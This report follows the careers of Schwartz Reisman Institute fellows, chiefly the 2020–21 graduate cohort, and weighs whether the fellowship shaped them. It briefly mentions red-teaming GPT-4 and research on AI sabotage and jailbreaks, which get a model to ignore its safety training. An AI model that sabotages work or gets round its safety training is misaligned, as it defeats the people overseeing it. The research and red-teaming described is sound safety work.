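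Two other researchers, both listed by SRI as faculty affiliates, work on related questions. Atrisha Sarkar, a computer scientist who uses game theory, has worked with Hadfield on AI agents that learn which norms a group actually enforces. The philosopher Travis LaCroix published a book on value alignment in 2025. Neither was a graduate fellow in the three cohorts counted above, so Kolt, who began as a doctoral student with a project on auditing language models, is a more relevant example for someone deciding whether to apply for the graduate fellowship.

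## Where do fellows go next, and how much does the fellowship help?

Most graduate fellows from SRI's first cohort seem to have stayed in universities, and a few now work mainly on AI governance. It is much harder to tell whether the fellowship helped them reach those positions, because many had strong records before SRI chose them.

### The first cohort

SRI publicises former fellows who do well, so its news is a poor guide to what usually happens. Following everyone in one cohort gives a fairer picture, and the fifteen graduate fellows of 2020–21 have had the most time to find jobs. The table covers all but Yang Liu, Evi Micha, Lillio Mok and Maayan Shvo, and uses the same definitions as the earlier count of research topics. The absence of these four from the table is not evidence that they left research. Shvo's fellowship project was about alignment, so the true share working on governance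 or alignment could be higher than the table shows.

| Latest known post | AI governance or alignment | Borderline | Neither or unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University | Kolt, Konikoff | Creager, Enman-Beech, Marinett, McIlroy-Young | Leferink, van Geuns |
| Company | – | Madras | – |
| Government | – | – | Haghzare |
| Still studying | – | – | Macklin |

At least five of the fifteen are now assistant professors: Noam Kolt, Daniel Konikoff, Elliot Creager, Matthew Marinett and Suzanne van Geuns. John Enman-Beech also teaches law at the University of Alberta.

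The borderline group is the largest, and most of its members work on questions that regulators face. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Matthew Marinett* describes research on how to hold businesses accountable when they govern technology and intellectual property, including through content moderation and automated decisions. Enman-Beech studies the contracts that bind people to social media platforms and gig-work apps, according to the University of Alberta's *Jack Enman-Beech*. Creager's fellowship project was about alignment, but the lab Creager now runs at the University of Waterloo has a broader aim, which Creager describes in *Elliot Creager* as building reliable and equitable AI that gives users more say over their data.

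In June 2025, David Madras was at Google DeepMind, still working on fairness. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, examines a common test for unfairness, comparing a model's performance across groups of people. It shows that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data accurately describe a population with existing disparities. It recommends stating the assumed causes of the differences between groups, then checking whether the data fit those assumptions. A law that simply required equal accuracy could therefore approve an unfair model or reject a fair one.

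Reid McIlroy-Young has moved somewhat closer to governance. His fellowship project was about making chess programs play more like people. By February 2025 he was a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, working on AI for fairer hiring decisions, according to the University of Chicago's *Bridging the Gap Between Artificial and Human Intelligence* (2025).

The other four mostly stayed with the subjects they had before:

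- Van Geuns, who studied online "seduction forums" as a fellow, became an assistant professor of religious studies at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in autumn 2026, after a postdoctoral post at Princeton. The Immanent Frame's *Suzanne van Geuns* gives the title of her forthcoming book as *Computational Creep: Sex and Success in the Intelligence Age*.
- Charlotte Leferink, who compared human and machine vision, is a research associate and lecturer in psychology and brain sciences, according to Dartmouth's *Charlotte A Leferink*.
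- Shabnam Haghzare, who studied automated vehicles for older adults, was an AI consultant at Quebec's public health institute, according to The Gerontologist Podcast's *Automated Vehicles for People with Dementia with Dr. Shabnam Haghzare*. The interview dates from September 2023, and Haghzare may have moved since.
- Jillian Macklin was still studying for a combined medical degree and doctorate at Toronto, according to T-CAIREM's *Jillian Macklin*, which is undated.

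A fellow from this cohort was more likely to become a professor than to specialise in AI governance. That is unsurprising, since only three of the fifteen started with projects clearly about governance or alignment. Of those three, Kolt still works on governance, Creager has moved to the edge of the field, and Shvo is not included in the count. Konikoff joined the field from a neighbouring subject.

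### Kolt and Konikoff

Kolt practised corporate and international law before the doctorate. According to the Federmann Cyber Security Center's page *Noam Kolt*, Kolt advised Google DeepMind on research while a student and joined OpenAI's red team for GPT-4. The red team was a group of outside experts who tried to make the model misbehave so that OpenAI could fix the faults. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so this work probably came after the SRI year.

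Kolt was an obvious candidate for a red team after spending that year on how to audit language models. But the topic was already in Kolt's fellowship application, so it cannot have come from SRI. Kolt also held a fellowship at Toronto's Centre for Ethics, which makes it even harder to tell how much SRI helped.

Kolt is now an assistant professor in the law faculty and the school of computer science and engineering at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and leads the university's Governance of AI Lab. The Institute for Law & AI's *Noam Kolt* lists publications in law reviews and at the main machine learning conferences. Few legal scholars publish in both. Kolt is close to the kind of researcher SRI says it wants to produce, and is the cohort's clearest success in AI governance.

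Konikoff started in criminology. His fellowship project examined the digital tools that Canadian police use for investigation and surveillance, especially a database for tracking people thought to be at risk. In April 2024, he defended his doctoral thesis on how Canada governs police technology (University of Toronto, 2024).

Before taking up an academic post, Konikoff directed the privacy, technology and surveillance programme at the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, which campaigns and litigates for individual rights. He led its advocacy on new federal legislation covering AI and cybersecurity, according to the University of Alberta's *Welcome to new hire* (2024). This is the most direct policy job that any of these eleven people is known to have held.

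He joined Alberta's sociology department in July 2024 and has since finished a project on the governance of police facial recognition. He also teaches a course on surveillance. His career is a useful example for applicants from the social sciences because he reached AI governance by studying the police, an institution that uses AI, and did not need a technical degree.

### After a postdoctoral fellowship

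Travis LaCroix and Atrisha Sarkar held postdoctoral fellowships at SRI and then became professors. LaCroix, a philosopher, studied the legal and social regulation of AI in posts at SRI and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. He then taught at Dalhousie University in Nova Scotia before moving to Durham University in England.

Sarkar came to SRI from industry, where she had worked for eight years, mostly at IBM. She had a doctorate in computer science from Waterloo and spent two years at SRI working with Gillian Hadfield. In early 2025 she was about to become an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at Western University in Ontario.

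A postdoctoral fellowship is more likely than the graduate fellowship to change somebody's career. It is a full-time job, and Sarkar spent two years working with a legal scholar on questions that a computer science department might not have paid her to study. But LaCroix and Sarkar are only two fellows, and both did well enough for SRI to invite them back, as they are among the faculty affiliates it announced in 2025. Postdoctoral fellows who left research would not be on that list.

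SRI often brings former fellows back, so for those who stay in academic research, the connection can last much longer than the year. SRI welcomed eight faculty affiliates and three postdoctoral fellows in that announcement, and five of the eleven had already held one of its fellowships. The five were LaCroix, Sarkar and three former graduate fellows: Konikoff and Sharon Ferguson, who became faculty affiliates, and Jessica Hall, who became a postdoctoral fellow. Ferguson, who uses data from workplace messaging platforms to study teamwork, was about to start as an assistant professor of management science and engineering at Waterloo. Creager is now a faculty affiliate too.

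### Did the fellowship make the difference?

The fellowship most plausibly helps by putting fellows in contact with other disciplines. A law student writing about auditing AI needs to know what an audit can detect, and can easily ask computer scientists at a weekly meeting. The best example comes from SRI's faculty fellows, who are professors. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Inaugural SRI Faculty Fellows build bridges between disciplines and forge new areas* reports on four of them from 2020–21, including the computer scientist Aleksandar Nikolov.

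Nikolov works on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the results of an analysis will be almost the same whether or not any one person's data is included. Under most privacy laws, the test is instead whether somebody could identify an individual from the published information. The two standards can give different results. Suppose a hospital publishes its patients' average age every day, without names. If one patient is admitted on Tuesday and nobody leaves, anyone who knows the number of patients can work out the new patient's age from Monday's and Tuesday's averages, even though each average looks anonymous on its own. Differential privacy would require the hospital to add enough random noise to hide any one person's effect on the average.

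During the fellowship, Nikolov worked on this mismatch with David Lie, Nicolas Papernot and the law professor Lisa Austin. They wrote a blog post, expanded it into an article for a privacy law conference, and met a member of Parliament to explain the shortcomings of a federal privacy bill. Nikolov says the project reached privacy lawyers and regulators, a new audience for him.

This is good evidence that SRI can turn technical research into policy work, but weaker evidence about what a student will get, because professors have money to hire people and the standing to start a project with colleagues, and because SRI chose which accounts to publish. The final reports that graduate fellows must submit would be more informative, particularly any from fellows who found the year a waste of time.

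Fellows may also benefit from access to SRI's two chairs, Duvenaud and Grosse. They were appointed three years after the first cohort finished, so their appointments cannot explain that cohort's careers, but a fellow today may gain more from SRI in alignment research than Creager or Shvo did. The fellowship does not include supervision by either chair, so a student has to approach them.

The main reason for doubt is that SRI picks people who were likely to succeed anyway. Several members of the first cohort had the relevant experience before they arrived:

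- **Creager** had been a research scientist at a semiconductor company for two years, and then an intern and student researcher at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories.
- **Madras** had also been an intern at Google Brain, under the researcher Alexander D'Amour. Google later merged that laboratory into Google DeepMind, where both were working when they co-wrote the 2025 fairness paper.
- **Konikoff** had written a public report on big data in criminal justice for the Broadbent Institute's *Daniel Konikoff* series of research publications in June 2019.
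- **Marinett** had practised law at a large firm, and held a federal doctoral scholarship from 2018 to 2021 as well as two earlier awards.

Madras's case is the most telling, because the contact that best explains the job at Google DeepMind dates from before the fellowship. Madras had also already attended a summer institute on AI and society, run partly by a law school, so meeting people from other fields was not new. Konikoff did not need SRI's required blog post or op-ed to start writing for the public.

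The fellowship's money probably didn't make much difference. SRI was one of five funders of Haghzare's research on older adults' acceptance of automated vehicles, along with the federal health research agency and Uber Canada, according to UHN Research's *Self-Driving Towards the Future*. A C$7,500 stipend could pay for a set of interviews, but these students would probably have finished their doctorates without it.

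Even the link between Kolt and Hadfield, which led to joint publications, may not be due to the fellowship. Hadfield was a professor in the faculty where Kolt was a doctoral student, so they could easily have met without SRI. The fellowship matters more for people who would otherwise have no reason to meet, such as a criminologist and a machine learning researcher.

On this evidence, the graduate fellowship probably changes whom fellows know and what they read more than it changes where they later work. These changes could still be valuable, but they will not show up in lists of former fellows and their jobs.

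### What would settle the question

To estimate the fellowship's effect, researchers could compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed out, whose names SRI should already have. Those applicants also wanted the fellowship and had almost equally good proposals, so a large difference in what the two groups did later would probably be due to the fellowship. Comparing fellows with Toronto doctoral students in general would be misleading, since SRI selects for promise.

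The difficulty is that the groups would be small. Suppose SRI compared the five weakest successful applicants with the five strongest unsuccessful ones from each of six years, giving 30 people in each group. If nine of the fellows and six of the others were working on AI governance five years later, the fellowship might have raised a person's chances from 20% to 30%. That would be a big effect for such a small programme, but a gap of three people could easily arise by chance. SRI also tries to balance each cohort, so it may not have a simple ranking that shows who the near misses were.

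Changes that happen sooner and more often would be easier to detect. SRI could check whether fellows write more papers with people from other disciplines than applicants who narrowly missed out, or more often add a policy chapter to a technical thesis. It could also choose the last few fellows each year by lottery from a shortlist of equally good applicants, which would remove most of the doubt about whether differences come from the fellowship or from who was selected. Applicants could ask SRI whether it has made such a comparison and what it found.

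### Two routes from outside Toronto

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a research programme that pairs people who want to work on AI safety with experienced mentors, including Duvenaud. It is open to people with no connection to Toronto. MATS's page *David Duvenaud* lists his work under forecasting, strategy and the effects of AI on society. His main question there is how to keep states and institutions serving human interests once AGI exists, which is closer to governance than to machine learning. During his 2023–24 sabbatical at Anthropic, he led the team that evaluated models for alignment. He also ran projects on sabotage by AI systems and on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training.

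The main phase of MATS is full-time and lasts about three months, which at 40 hours a week is roughly 480 hours of AI safety research. An SRI fellowship involves perhaps 60 hours of meetings and seminars, and fellows mostly continue an existing thesis. MATS therefore suits someone who wants to change fields or test whether they are good at this research. The SRI fellowship is better for a student who already has a suitable topic and does not want to interrupt a degree.

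CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, offers a postdoctoral fellowship in AI safety. Silviu Pitis held one at the Vector Institute before taking a post at the University of Michigan. The CIFAR fellowship is more comparable to SRI's postdoctoral posts than to its graduate fellowship, but unlike those posts, it is specifically for AI safety. Pay, dates and eligibility for both MATS and the CIFAR fellowship can change between rounds, so applicants should check the current call.
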